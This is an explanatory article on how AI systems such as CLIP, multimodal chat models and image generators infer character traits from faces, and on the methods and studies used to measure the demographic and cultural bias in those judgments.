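# Stereotyped trait attribution from faces by AI systems: how it is measured and what demographic and cultural bias has been found

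## What face impressions are and how AI systems come to form them

A trait impression is a judgment of a stranger's character, such as how trustworthy, dominant or competent they are, based only on their face. People form such impressions all the time, and so do many AI systems that work with images, including chat assistants that accept photographs, models that match pictures with captions, and programs that draw a person from a written description. The psychologists Over and Cook note in a review that people's impressions are rarely accurate, yet influence hiring, criminal sentencing and elections.

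*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) opens with two faces side by side and the question of which person looks more trustworthy. Both faces are computer-generated, so the question has no correct answer, yet people typically pick the same one. Researchers can predict the choice because they designed the faces to elicit it. They collected ratings of many faces, identified the features of shape and texture associated with looking trustworthy, and adjusted those features on a base face.

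People judge traits from faces quickly. In *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) ran five experiments, each on a single trait, in which people saw unfamiliar faces for a tenth of a second or longer. Judgments after a tenth of a second correlated highly with judgments that other viewers made with no time limit, and longer viewing did not significantly raise the correlation. As viewing time increased from a tenth to half a second, viewers' judgments became more negative and their confidence rose. Agreement between viewers does not show that their judgments are accurate, because a whole population can rely on the same misleading cue. Psychologists widely regard character inferences from faces as errors.

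The belief that such inferences are sound underlies physiognomy, the practice of reading character from facial features. Physiognomy had followers in ancient Greece, Rome and China. The Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater made it fashionable in Europe in the 1770s, and in the nineteenth century it became a basis for scientific racism. Cesare Lombroso, the founder of criminal anthropology, believed that thieves had small wandering eyes and squashed noses, and he gave expert testimony at several criminal trials (Oosterhof and Todorov, 2008, *The functional basis of face evaluation*). Scientists now class physiognomy as a pseudoscience.

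### The valence-dominance model

Oosterhof and Todorov asked whether the many traits that people read into faces can be reduced to a few. They first had 55 students write whatever came to mind about photographs of strangers. The photographs showed 66 amateur actors in their twenties, all with neutral expressions and grey T-shirts. Fourteen kinds of trait covered 68% of the students' 1,134 descriptions. The researchers added dominance because it is important in theories of how people perceive one another. They then recruited 327 people to rate the faces from 1 to 9, with a separate group for each trait. They dropped two traits on which raters agreed too little, which left 13.

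Averaging over the raters gives a table with 66 rows, one for each face, and 13 columns, one for each trait. Many of the columns nearly repeat one another, since a face that scores high on one pleasant trait tends to score high on the others. Principal component analysis uses this repetition to summarize the table. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the faces out the most, so that one number per face preserves as much as possible of the differences between them. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and further components can be found in the same way. A trait's loading on a component, from −1 to 1, measures how closely the ratings of that trait follow the component.

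In Oosterhof and Todorov's analysis, the first component accounted for 63.3% of the variance in the average ratings and the second for 18.3%. A third added less than 6% and had no clear meaning. Favourable traits all loaded positively on the first component and unfavourable ones negatively, so they named it valence, which is roughly how well-meaning the person looks. Dominance, aggressiveness and confidence loaded highest on the second, which they named dominance, or how powerful the person looks. *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* (Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow, 2025) lists the original loadings as 0.94 on the first component and −0.06 on the second for trustworthiness, and −0.24 and 0.92 for dominance. Each of the two traits can therefore stand in for a whole component, so researchers can collect two ratings per face instead of thirteen.

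Trustworthiness and dominance had helped to define the components, which could have explained why the two traits matched them so well. Oosterhof and Todorov therefore reran the analysis without either trait. Trustworthiness ratings still correlated at 0.92 with the new first component, and dominance ratings at 0.87 with the new second one.

Oosterhof and Todorov also looked for the facial features behind the two dimensions, trustworthiness and dominance, using a computer model of face shape and ratings of 300 generated faces. When they exaggerated the features that made a face look untrustworthy, viewers began to see anger; at the trustworthy extreme, they saw happiness. Exaggerating dominance took a face from feminine and baby-faced to masculine and mature. Oosterhof and Todorov concluded that people overextend a useful skill. Reading a real smile or scowl helps people decide whom to approach,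 but a resting face can resemble a faint smile merely because of its structure, and viewers then judge its owner to be friendly. That would explain why people agree even when their impressions are wrong. Over and Cook instead attribute these impressions to cultural learning. The difference is relevant to AI systems because what a culture teaches is likely to leave traces in its books and captions.

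The model as first stated rests on agreement between average ratings, which can be high even when individuals agree only weakly. Oosterhof and Todorov report reliabilities above 0.90 for the traits they kept, but with about 22 raters per trait, a reliability of 0.90 requires an average correlation of only about 0.3 between pairs of raters. *Face evaluation*, a later review of this line of research, calls for models of individual raters because complex judgments depend heavily on the participant and on how that participant responds to particular faces.

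The other caution is that the faces were young, expressionless and European, as *Social face evaluation* notes. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) used about 1,000 far more varied faces, including simulated children, and found a correlation of −0.81 between looking trustworthy and looking dominant, whereas earlier studies had usually found one near −0.2. The children's faces did not account for the difference. So the independence of the two dimensions seems to depend partly on whose faces are in the set. In a later cross-cultural test, most world regions also yielded a third component.

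### Warmth, competence and the halo effect

Audits of AI systems often take their trait words from a related theory, the stereotype content model. It holds that people judge social groups mainly on warmth (whether the group means well) and competence (whether it can carry out its intentions). Sutherland notes that this closely resembles the theory of face impressions, since both start from the need to tell friend from threat. Warmth and valence are closely related, but competence and dominance are less so. The second component in the 2008 study had its highest loadings on dominance, aggressiveness and confidence, and a face can look forceful without looking capable, so an audit can't use one trait as a measure of the other.

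The halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated good traits such as intelligence, complicates all of these ratings. In Oosterhof and Todorov's data, ratings of attractiveness correlated at 0.79 with ratings of trustworthiness. This correlation does not establish whether attractiveness causes the favourable judgment, because attractive faces may also differ from others in expression or age. To investigate this, Gulati (2025) studied how beauty filters change people's ratings, and produced a set of 924 images rated for attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness and other qualities. The halo effect does not appear for every trait in every set of faces. Peterson and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.01) between looking attractive and looking smart, partly because their set included children's faces.

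### Four kinds of system

**Predictors trained on human ratings** form impressions by design. Peterson and colleagues gathered just over a million judgments of their synthetic faces, covering 34 attributes with at least 30 raters for each face and attribute. The attributes ranged from those that people read off a face, such as age, to those that they read into it, such as trustworthiness. An image-generating network had already assigned each face a list of 512 numbers. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to the average human rating:

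predicted rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

where the z's describe the face and the w's are the fitted weights. For most attributes the formula explained between half and four-fifths of the variance in ratings of faces that it had not been fitted to. Moving a face's numbers in the direction of the weights also produces a version of the same face that looks more trustworthy, or less. The source of the impressions is plain in this case. They are those of the raters, who were mostly White and North American, and the output is a forecast of what such raters would think, with no claim about the person in the picture.

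**CLIP models** learn from images paired with text rather than from ratings. Radford, Kim and colleagues built the first one at OpenAI from 400 million images and their accompanying text on the public internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates in a space shared by both networks. At each training step, the networks receive 32,768 images with their captions, which makes over a billion possible image-caption pairs, of which only 32,768 are real. Training moves the embeddings of real pairs closer together in direction and those of false pairs further apart.

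Cosine similarity measures how closely a caption matches a face, and a two-dimensional example shows how it works. Suppose the caption "a photo of a trustworthy person" lies at (4, 3) and a face at (3, 4). Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Dividing that by the product of the two points' distances from the origin, 5 × 5 = 25, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. A second face at (4, −3) gives (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28, so the caption fits the first face better. Moving the first face out to (6, 8) would not change its score, because only direction matters. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) uses cosine similarity to score faces against words for warmth and competence.

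CLIP learns from captioned images without ratings of trustworthiness, so any association it forms between faces and trustworthiness has to come from the captions. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested 43 CLIP models for such associations, using Peterson and colleagues' set of faces and human ratings for comparison. The more people agreed about an attribute, the more closely the models matched their ratings, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 in the three families of models. Wolfe and colleagues infer that the more widely a society shares an impression, the more strongly models trained on its data acquire it. Part of this pattern would appear anyway, because when people agree little about an attribute, their average rating is largely noise, which no model can match closely.

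Their comparison of training sets is harder to dismiss. It used 29 models that other researchers had trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion captioned images to study the effect of scale. Only the models trained on the largest set formed human-like impressions of trustworthiness and sexuality, neither of which a photograph can show. More data improved the models' performance on their ordinary tasks and also made them reproduce subtle prejudices more closely.

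**Multimodal chat models**, such as GPT-5 and Claude, accept images and answer in text, and they can acquire face impressions in more than one way. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that some vision-language models reuse CLIP's image encoder unchanged and train only the language part. These models can inherit CLIP's associations through the encoder. Written language is another possible source. Lehr and colleagues cite Shakespeare's Caesar, who distrusts Cassius for his "lean and hungry look", though they initially doubted that such passages are detailed enough to teach a model which features go with which trait.

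GPT-4o learned a fairly general way of judging faces as people do. Lehr and colleagues showed it pairs of rhesus macaques, one of which people had rated as nice and the other as mean, and asked which monkey was more trustworthy. Its choices followed the human ratings. Memorised descriptions of particular faces could not explain this, because its training data almost certainly held no such judgments of these animals.

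A chat model's answer may also reflect ideas about how one ought to answer. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) cites recent studies in which models' attractiveness ratings showed something like the human tendency to give socially desirable answers. It also cautions against taking a match between model and human ratings as evidence that models and people perceive faces the same way. Both sets of ratings may depend on the words that people have long attached to similar faces. Outsiders can hardly tell how much each influence contributes to a commercial model's ratings, because the makers of these models do not publish their training data.

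**Image generators** work in the opposite direction, producing a face from a trait word. Several versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to convert the prompt into numbers that guide image generation, so CLIP's associations can affect the images. Wolfe and colleagues tested this with a classifier they had fitted to the human-rated faces. On images from one version, Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, the classifier recovered the intended impression almost perfectly for attractiveness (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no errors) but much less well for looking smart (0.65).

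Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) examined 1,344 images from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The prompt "competent person" produced fewer women than men, while "warm person" and the bare prompt "person" both produced women more often. The word "competent" therefore shifted the balance towards men, while "warm" may have had little or no effect.

### Three senses of bias

Research on these systems uses the word "bias" for three separate faults, and a system can have one without the others.

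As Lehr and colleagues use the term, any judgement of character from a face is a bias. A hiring tool that scores applicants' competence from their photographs is biased in this sense even if its average scores are identical for every race, gender and age group, because each individual score is based on nothing relevant to competence.

In other work on AI fairness, the most familiar sense of bias is scoring groups differently. It is measured by the demographic gap, the difference in a trait score between groups of faces defined by race, gender or age. Whether a gap counts as a bias depends on the standard used. Hausladen and colleagues explicitly use statistical neutrality. If the prompt "CEO" lies closer to men's faces than to women's, they call that a gender bias, even though more men than women run large American companies. An auditor who used real frequencies as the standard could find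 a smaller bias or none in the same data.

Bias can also mean reproducing one culture's judgments as though they were everyone's. Peterson and colleagues' model predicts the impressions of a mostly White, North American public, and the CLIP models in Wolfe and colleagues' study learned from English-language captions. Either kind of system might show no demographic gap and still be wrong about how viewers in another country would see the same face. Comparing its scores with more American ratings would not reveal the error.

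## Deciding whether a system is judged against impressions or against character

A high trustworthiness score for a face can mean either that people who see the photograph will tend to trust its subject or that the subject deserves more trust than others do. An auditor has to settle which meaning a system's scores are meant to have before calculating any error rate, because the same score can accurately predict viewers' opinions and still be wrong about the person. Yonemitsu and Imano (2026), in *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect*, report that generative AI consistently rated attractive faces higher on qualities such as intelligence, trustworthiness and sociability. People tend to do the same, so the ratings may predict viewers' impressions well, but they are wrong as descriptions of the people photographed unless attractive people really do have more of these qualities.

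Researchers distinguish personality recognition from personality perception (Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues, 2019, *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis*). In personality recognition, a system estimates someone's real personality, which researchers generally measure by questionnaire. In personality perception, it estimates the personality that observers attribute to that person, also known as apparent personality. *First impressions*, a survey of apparent-personality systems (not the Willis and Todorov paper with the same main title), treats apparent personality as a function of the person, the situation and the observer. Accuracy in apparent-personality research therefore means closeness to the annotators' judgments, and a claim of accuracy is incomplete unless it specifies who the annotators were.

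A claim about character needs evidence that does not come from looking at the face, such as a questionnaire, reports from colleagues or a record of behaviour. Agreement among viewers is not such evidence. Products have made claims about character anyway. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) note in slides for *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* that the hiring-software company HireVue once promised "excellent insight" into applicants' personality traits from video assessments. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes an app that needs one photograph with a neutral expression. The app classed the writer as a "bear" and treated a broad jawline as a sign of long-term commitment. Chat models can also produce judgments about whom to hire or who looks criminal, and these are claims about character too.

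### How the ChaLearn labels record impressions

The ChaLearn First Impressions dataset is commonly used to build systems that predict apparent personality. It contains 10,000 clips, averaging about 15 seconds, from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera, so annotators could hear the speakers as well as see them. The labels cover the Big Five, psychology's most widely used set of personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (which ChaLearn reverses and calls emotional stability). A further label records whom the annotators would rather invite to a job interview.

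Annotators compared two clips at a time. For each trait, they chose the speaker who seemed to show more of it or answered "Don't know". They compared about 345,000 pairs, so the average clip appeared in about 69 comparisons. Only one annotator judged each pair, so the data can't be used to measure how often two people would have agreed.

Most learning methods need a number for each clip, so the dataset's makers converted the choices into scores with a Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The model gives every clip a strength on each trait. If clips A and B have strengths a and b, then

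probability of choosing A over B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The probability is 50% when a and b have equal strengths, and it approaches 100% as a's strength increases relative to b's. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths that make the annotators' choices most probable, then rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

For years, researchers used only these final scores. In *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) went back to the original choices. For pairs of speakers from different groups, they counted how often annotators chose the speaker from each group and how often that group's speaker had the higher final score.

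| Pair and label | Annotators chose the first group | First group had the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men, openness | 53.6% | 59.6% |
| Women against men, job interview | 51.8% | 53.6% |
| White against African-American, openness | 53.6% | 59.1% |
| White against African-American, job interview | 53.0% | 56.8% |
| Asian against African-American, job interview | 53.3% | 60.9% |

Jacques Junior and colleagues conclude that the conversion to scores may magnify the annotators' biases. Some of the increase is simply arithmetic. Suppose that every woman's strength on openness exceeded every man's by exactly 0.14. Under the formula, annotators would choose the woman only about 53.5% of the time, because a single choice is mostly noise, but she would have the higher score in every pair. Fitting the model averages out the noise in individual choices and leaves the consistent preference,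 without necessarily adding any prejudice. The change still matters to the people scored, because an annotator with a slight preference often chooses against it, whereas software that ranks applicants by score applies it every time.

Jacques Junior and colleagues also looked at attractiveness and age, using pairs of White speakers of the same gender. The wider the gap in attractiveness, the more often annotators chose the more attractive speaker, and this tendency was stronger when both speakers were women. Annotators tended to favour younger women and, except on openness and extraversion, older men. The attractiveness and age estimates came from neural networks and were rough. The age network was off by about seven years on average, and the attractiveness network was trained on ratings from 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27.

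Nobody measured the speakers' real personalities, so a gap between groups does not by itself prove that the annotators were wrong. The men and women in these clips may have behaved differently. The age pattern is harder to explain this way, because being older helped men's ratings and hurt women's on some of the same traits.

### Why a perfect fit reproduces the bias

In a hypothetical example, two men are equally conscientious, but one is older. Impartial annotators would score both 0.50. The actual annotators favour older men, so they score the older man 0.54 and the younger 0.46.

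A predictor that fits the labels perfectly outputs 0.54 for the older man and 0.46 for the younger, with a measured error of zero, while one that treats the men alike outputs 0.50 for both, with a measured error of 0.04. A developer who picks the model with the lowest error will therefore pick the one that favours the older man. If an employer then interviews everyone who scores above 0.50, only the older man will get an interview.

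The general case takes two lines:

label = actual trait + raters' bias

prediction = label, so prediction − actual trait = raters' bias

For each person, the error about character equals the bias in the label. Testing on new clips does not reveal this bias, because annotators with the same preferences labelled those clips too. More training data from the same source would only help the model learn the bias more precisely. The argument applies to any predictor of human ratings, including the one Peterson and colleagues fitted to their One Million Impressions data.

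Pérez Principi and colleagues tried to use the annotators' biases to improve prediction. Their best model of the ChaLearn labels combined the images and sound with separate estimates of each speaker's age, facial expression and attractiveness. Adding these estimates makes sense for a system that forecasts opinion, but it would make a hiring tool worse, even though the benchmark score would go up in both cases.

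### Portraits and the slide from impressions to trust

Some studies use impressions to draw conclusions about behaviour. In *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe*, Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2020) asked whether Europeans had become more trusting over the centuries. They used portraits because people from past centuries can't be surveyed. They built an algorithm that detects the positions of facial muscles, such as those used in smiling, and converts them into scores for how trustworthy and how dominant a face looks. They trained it on computer-generated faces that other researchers had designed, using Oosterhof and Todorov's model, to look more or less trustworthy or dominant.

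The algorithm's trustworthiness scores correlated at 0.85 with the intended levels on generated faces that were new to it. On 768 modern photographs of real people, its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.22 for trustworthiness and 0.16 for dominance, which means they shared about 5% and 3% of their variance with those ratings. Safra and colleagues expected a small correlation because the generated faces lacked hair and skin texture, which influence real viewers. They also tested the algorithm for known human biases, and it rated women, younger adults and smiling faces as more trustworthy. They did not compare its scores with human ratings of the portraits themselves, because old-fashioned clothes and painting styles might have swayed the raters.

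They then scored 1,962 portraits from the National Portrait Gallery in London and 4,106 from an online collection of Western European art. Trustworthiness scores rose over time in both collections, and national income per person predicted the rise better than time alone. The article states that the algorithm does not measure anyone's actual trustworthiness, yet it calls the results "suggestive of an actual shift in social trust".

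The main support for that step comes from 2,277 selfies taken in six cities, which scored higher in places where surveys had found more trust between people. But the survey figures describe whole countries, so there are only six of them, and the number of selfies makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, object that Safra and colleagues confuse looking trustworthy with trusting behaviour. People also smile when they are uncomfortable or trying to deceive. Spanton and Guest add that the generated training faces were all white, that the raters who set the standard for sitters from earlier centuries were mostly modern Westerners, and that only a privileged few had their portraits painted. Safra and colleagues concede that their result may hold only for the elite. Spanton and Guest cite the article under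 a title that lacks the word "perceived", which appears in its present title.

Their most serious charge is that the algorithm would automate physiognomy even if it reflected only perceptions, because it makes a human bias systematic. That seems too broad, since auditors need models of human impressions to find out whether a machine has absorbed them, and measuring a stereotype does not mean endorsing it. The charge is much stronger when someone uses the scores to draw conclusions about the people portrayed or the society they lived in. The algorithm is also a poor guide even to impressions, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.16.

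### The evidence that faces reveal something

Photographs may still carry some information about personality, despite physiognomy's bad record. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) make the most careful case that they do in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*. They recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through advertisements on social networks and asked them to fill in a 75-item personality questionnaire and upload photographs of themselves. After screening out careless answers and unusable pictures, they had 12,447 people and 31,367 images. One neural network turned each face into 128 numbers, and another used those numbers to predict the person's questionnaire scores, with separate models for men and women.

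On 1,245 people not used in training, the correlations between the network's predictions and self-reported scores ranged from 0.14 for women's openness to 0.36 for men's conscientiousness, with an average of 0.243. The paper lists two companies among its authors' affiliations, but the objection to ChaLearn does not apply to its design. The network was tested against people's descriptions of themselves, so it could not succeed merely by copying strangers' impressions. Kachur and colleagues add that strangers' personality ratings correlate with people's own answers at between −0.01 and 0.29.

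Earlier results were inconsistent, as Kachur and colleagues acknowledge. The largest correlations came from composite faces, which average many people with high or low scores and so remove most individual differences. One such study reached 0.78 for extraversion, while a study that used selfies found correlations between 0.02 and 0.21. None of this work on the Big Five tests whether people who look trustworthy or competent actually are, and audits of AI systems usually examine those two judgments.

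### What a correlation of 0.2 means for one person

Suppose that face scores and a real trait correlate at 0.2 and that both follow a bell curve. Take someone whose face score is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people. The best estimate of their trait is then

0.2 × 1 = 0.2 standard deviations above average

and the spread of real values around that estimate is

√(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.98 standard deviations

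Seeing the photograph reduces the uncertainty about this person's trait by about 2%, from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.98. Among people with this face score, 95% fall between 1.7 standard deviations below average and 2.1 above, a range that includes nearly everyone in the population. This person has about a 58% chance of being above average on the trait.

Face scores are hardly better for comparing two people. Of two strangers, the one with the higher face score also has more of the trait about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kachur and colleagues report 58%, based on their slightly higher average correlation. If an employer wanted the most conscientious fifth of applicants and shortlisted the top fifth by face score, about 28% of the shortlist would belong there, compared with 20% if the shortlist were chosen at random.

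Giving everyone the average score produces a mean error of about 0.80 standard deviations. Kachur and colleagues report larger mean errors, between 0.89 and 1.04. Their predictions did contain some information, but they calculated the errors after standardising the predictions, which spreads them as widely as the real scores. Correlations this low do not justify predictions that differ so much from person to person. Moving every prediction most of the way back towards the average would reduce the mean error to about 0.77, only slightly better than the 0.80 achieved without the photograph. An auditor should therefore compare a product's error with the error from giving everyone the average score.

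A weak correlation can still be useful for describing large groups, and small advantages add up over thousands of decisions. Kachur and colleagues suggest uses where speed matters more than accuracy, such as recommending products. In hiring, the same speed means that many applicants can receive nearly uninformative judgments very cheaply.

### Faces and careers

Guenzel and colleagues applied an updated version of Kachur and colleagues' algorithm to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people with American MBA degrees. They looked for the combination of the five photo-based scores that best predicted pay, and called it "desirable" personality. Men in the top fifth on this measure earned 8.4% more in their first job after the degree than men in the bottom fifth. For women the difference was 11.8%. Controlling for race, attractiveness, age, image features and business school reduced the differences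 to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. By comparison, the pay gap between White and Black graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women.

These results are notable but do not validate the personality scores. As Gizmodo pointed out, none of the graduates took a personality test, so any link to character depends on Kachur and colleagues' earlier work with Russian speakers. The pay figures are also estimates, which a data company calculated from job title, employer, location and seniority, so the study links faces to kinds of job more directly than to individual salaries.

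In Kachur and colleagues' sample, men's self-ratings of agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at 0.41. Among the male graduates, the photo-based scores for the same two traits correlated at −0.30. Selection into business school might explain part of the reversal, but one would not expect it from a sound measure of both traits.

Guenzel and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores for 273 people across two photographs, one of them from a business-school directory and taken about eight years earlier on average. The scores were similar, which shows that the algorithm is consistent. An accurate measure has to be consistent, but this test does not establish accuracy, because a measure of jaw width or skin colour would also pass it.

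### Other explanations for the correlations

Kachur and colleagues asked for neutral expressions and no make-up, and removed images that software judged too expressive, but they acknowledge that traces of both may remain. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for smiling, glasses, blur and signs of digital retouching. They also tested the algorithm on laboratory photographs of people posing with different expressions, and found that its scores were stable between neutral and smiling faces. Expression therefore seems unlikely to account for the whole result. Neither study fully rules out the influence of grooming, and a well-kept beard or a careful haircut could plausibly reflect conscientiousness regardless of facial structure.

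People choose which photographs to upload, and Kachur and colleagues describe such photographs as "complex behavioural acts". They do not claim that facial structure explains their result. A conscientious volunteer, for example, may follow the lighting instructions more closely. Photographs taken by researchers under fixed conditions would remove these influences, and *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces* notes that most research on the accuracy of such judgments has used controlled images. One machine-learning study in Kachur and colleagues' review used three-dimensional face scans made under controlled conditions. Its correlations were between 0.11 and 0.21 for men and between −0.06 and 0.11 for women, so some signal may remain for men but little does for women. However, the study had only about 400 people of each gender, which may have been too few to train strong models.

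A photograph shows a person's age and often suggests their ethnicity, and a network could use these as proxies for character. Kachur and colleagues trained separate models for men and women, and most of their volunteers were White, so gender and race probably contributed little to the correlation between predicted and self-rated traits. Age could have contributed more, since the volunteers ranged from 18 to 60. If the older ones rated themselves as more organised, a network that detected only age would still predict conscientiousness better than chance. An auditor can test for this by checking whether the correlation persists among people of the same age, gender and ethnic group.

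In the graduate study, adding the controls cut the pay differences by about half or more. The remaining differences may still include some effect of race, because software inferred race from names and faces, and controlling for an imprecise measure removes only part of the effect. The software's classifications correlated with graduates' own answers at 0.77 for the Black category and only 0.51 for the Hispanic category.

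A face can predict a career because people's reactions to it affect how the career goes. *When Does Beauty Pay?*, another study of MBA graduates, found that attractive people had a career advantage that built up over a decade and was larger in management than in technical work. Guenzel and colleagues found no significant link between attractiveness and pay growth in the first five years, so the two studies do not fully agree on the timing. Neither result requires attractive people to have better characters.

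Treatment may also change personality. People who are treated warmly from childhood because of their faces may become more sociable, which Kachur and colleagues list among the reasons to expect a link between face and personality. The correlation would then be real but caused by prejudice. Guenzel and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and a Knowledge at Wharton article on their work mentions both biology and how others perceive a person. In a later version of the study, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) report that graduates earn more when the traits inferred from their photos suit their occupation. Employers who prefer people who look suited to the job would also produce this pattern.

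Guenzel and colleagues say they do not advocate screening applicants in this way. Their finding could mislead anyone who validates a hiring tool against career success. If employers have long favoured certain faces, a tool that scores the same faces highly will predict success well, and each company that adopts it will make the prediction more accurate.

Photographs that people choose themselves probably contain a little information about how they describe their own personalities. No one knows how much of that information comes from the face itself. None of the evidence supports a confident statement about an individual's character.

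### Whether chat models use what they see people do

A short video gives a system more information than a still image of a face because it also shows behaviour. In *Perception or Prejudice*, published in May 2026, Kang, Yan and colleagues tested whether multimodal chat models use that behaviour or merely guess well. They gave 27 models three tasks on 1,104 ChaLearn clips. The models rated each speaker on the Big Five using a five-level scale, explained their ratings, and answered multiple-choice questions about what happened in the clip, such as when a small change of expression occurred or which trait a certain gesture supported. Another AI model graded the explanations.

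Kang and colleagues counted a clip as correctly rated if at least half of the five ratings matched the labels, and as grounded if the model answered at least half of the questions correctly. Their "prejudice rate", the share of correctly rated clips on which the model failed the questions, averaged 51% across the models. The lowest rates were 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.5% for GPT-5.5. The rate was 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.7% for the older GPT-4o. On average, the models passed all three tasks on only 10.4% of clips, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed them on 33.5%.

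GPT-4o matched the labels on slightly more individual ratings than Claude Opus 4.6 (53.3% against 50.2%) but answered far fewer of the questions correctly (31.9% against 49.7%). Auditors who checked only the ratings would have ranked GPT-4o higher, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about the reasons behind a rating.

Still, "prejudice" is a strong word for what the rate measures. A model that is bad at the questions will almost automatically have a high rate. GPT-4o-mini answered 17.5% of them correctly, about what random guessing would achieve, and its rate was 87.9%. A model that fails to identify when a gesture occurred may still have used the gesture to rate the speaker. A model could also describe every gesture correctly and still base its rating on the speaker's age. A more direct test would vary the face, keep the behaviour the same and check whether the rating changes.

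The benchmark also has the same problem as its source, because its "correct" ratings are the ChaLearn scores, and a model is right when it agrees with the annotators' impressions. The reference explanations share this weakness, because a language model wrote them to justify ChaLearn ratings it had been given. A chat model could therefore pass all three tasks on every clip, citing real gestures at the right moments, and still reproduce the annotators' preference for White over African-American speakers.

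## Getting an impression out of a model

The way an auditor gets an impression from a model can change the result. Because CLIP does not answer questions, the auditor has to build a trait score from similarities between faces and captions. A chat model can be asked directly, but its answer can depend on the wording, the order of the options and whether the request triggers a refusal.

### Scoring faces with CLIP

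A face's similarity to a caption about trustworthiness is a poor score on its own, because part of it reflects how well the face fits captions about people in general. Researchers therefore subtract the face's similarity to another caption. Wolfe and colleagues use one that describes the opposite trait:

opposites score = cos(face, "a photo of someone who is trustworthy") − cos(face, "a photo of someone who is devious")

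Suppose face A has a similarity of 0.24 to the "trustworthy" caption and 0.21 to the "devious" caption, and face B has 0.26 and 0.25. Subtracting the second number from the first gives face A a score of 0.03 and face B a score of 0.01. Face B scores lower, even though it matches "trustworthy" better than face A does, because it matches "devious" almost as well.

Wolfe and colleagues checked the method on 900 pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes that volunteers had rated in earlier research. For nine OpenAI models, a picture's similarity to "something good" minus its similarity to "something bad" correlated with pleasantness ratings at between 0.67 and 0.78. The equivalent score for excitement had much weaker correlations, between 0.21 and 0.53, so researchers need to validate the method separately for each quality.

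The opposite caption needs its own word, such as "shy", because CLIP often ignores "not". Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for a plain blue shirt with no logos, in which CLIP misses the "no". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports that vision-language models completely fail to tell affirmative captions from negated ones.

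If a face has a similarity of 0.25 to "outgoing" and 0.22 to "shy", its score is the difference, 0.03. If the auditor replaced "shy" with "not outgoing", the second similarity might be 0.248, because CLIP responds mainly to the word "outgoing". The score would shrink to 0.002, and differences between faces would be mostly noise. Sammani and colleagues found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation and used it to make CLIP respond to "no" without retraining, but an auditor who did the same would be testing a modified model.

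Choosing a separate word does not fully solve the problem. Hausladen and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings of favourable and unfavourable trait words and found that opposites were not significantly further apart than words on the same side. The choice of word also changes the trait being measured. Peterson and colleagues' raters used a scale from "untrustworthy" to "trustworthy", but "devious" suggests cunning, and a person can be unreliable without being cunning. Wolfe and colleagues had no usable opposite for some attributes, including ethnicity and "electable", so they subtracted the similarity to "a photo of someone" instead.

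Hausladen and colleagues use a neutral caption for every trait:

neutral-baseline score = cos(face, "a photo of a trustworthy person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

They average this over several caption templates and, for a broad dimension such as warmth, over several words, including "friendly" and "sincere". They introduced the subtraction because demographic groups already differed on the neutral caption. Synthetic faces of Asian women matched the neutral caption significantly better than those of any other group, and synthetic faces of Black men matched it significantly worse.

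In a made-up example, faces from group A have an average similarity of 0.25 to the "trustworthy" caption and 0.24 to the neutral one. For group B the figures are 0.23 and 0.21. Group A scores 0.02 higher on the "trustworthy" caption alone. Subtracting the neutral similarity leaves group A with 0.01 and group B with 0.02, so group B now scores higher. Group A's original lead came from CLIP associating its faces more closely with the word "person". That difference is also worth reporting, but not as a difference in apparent trustworthiness.

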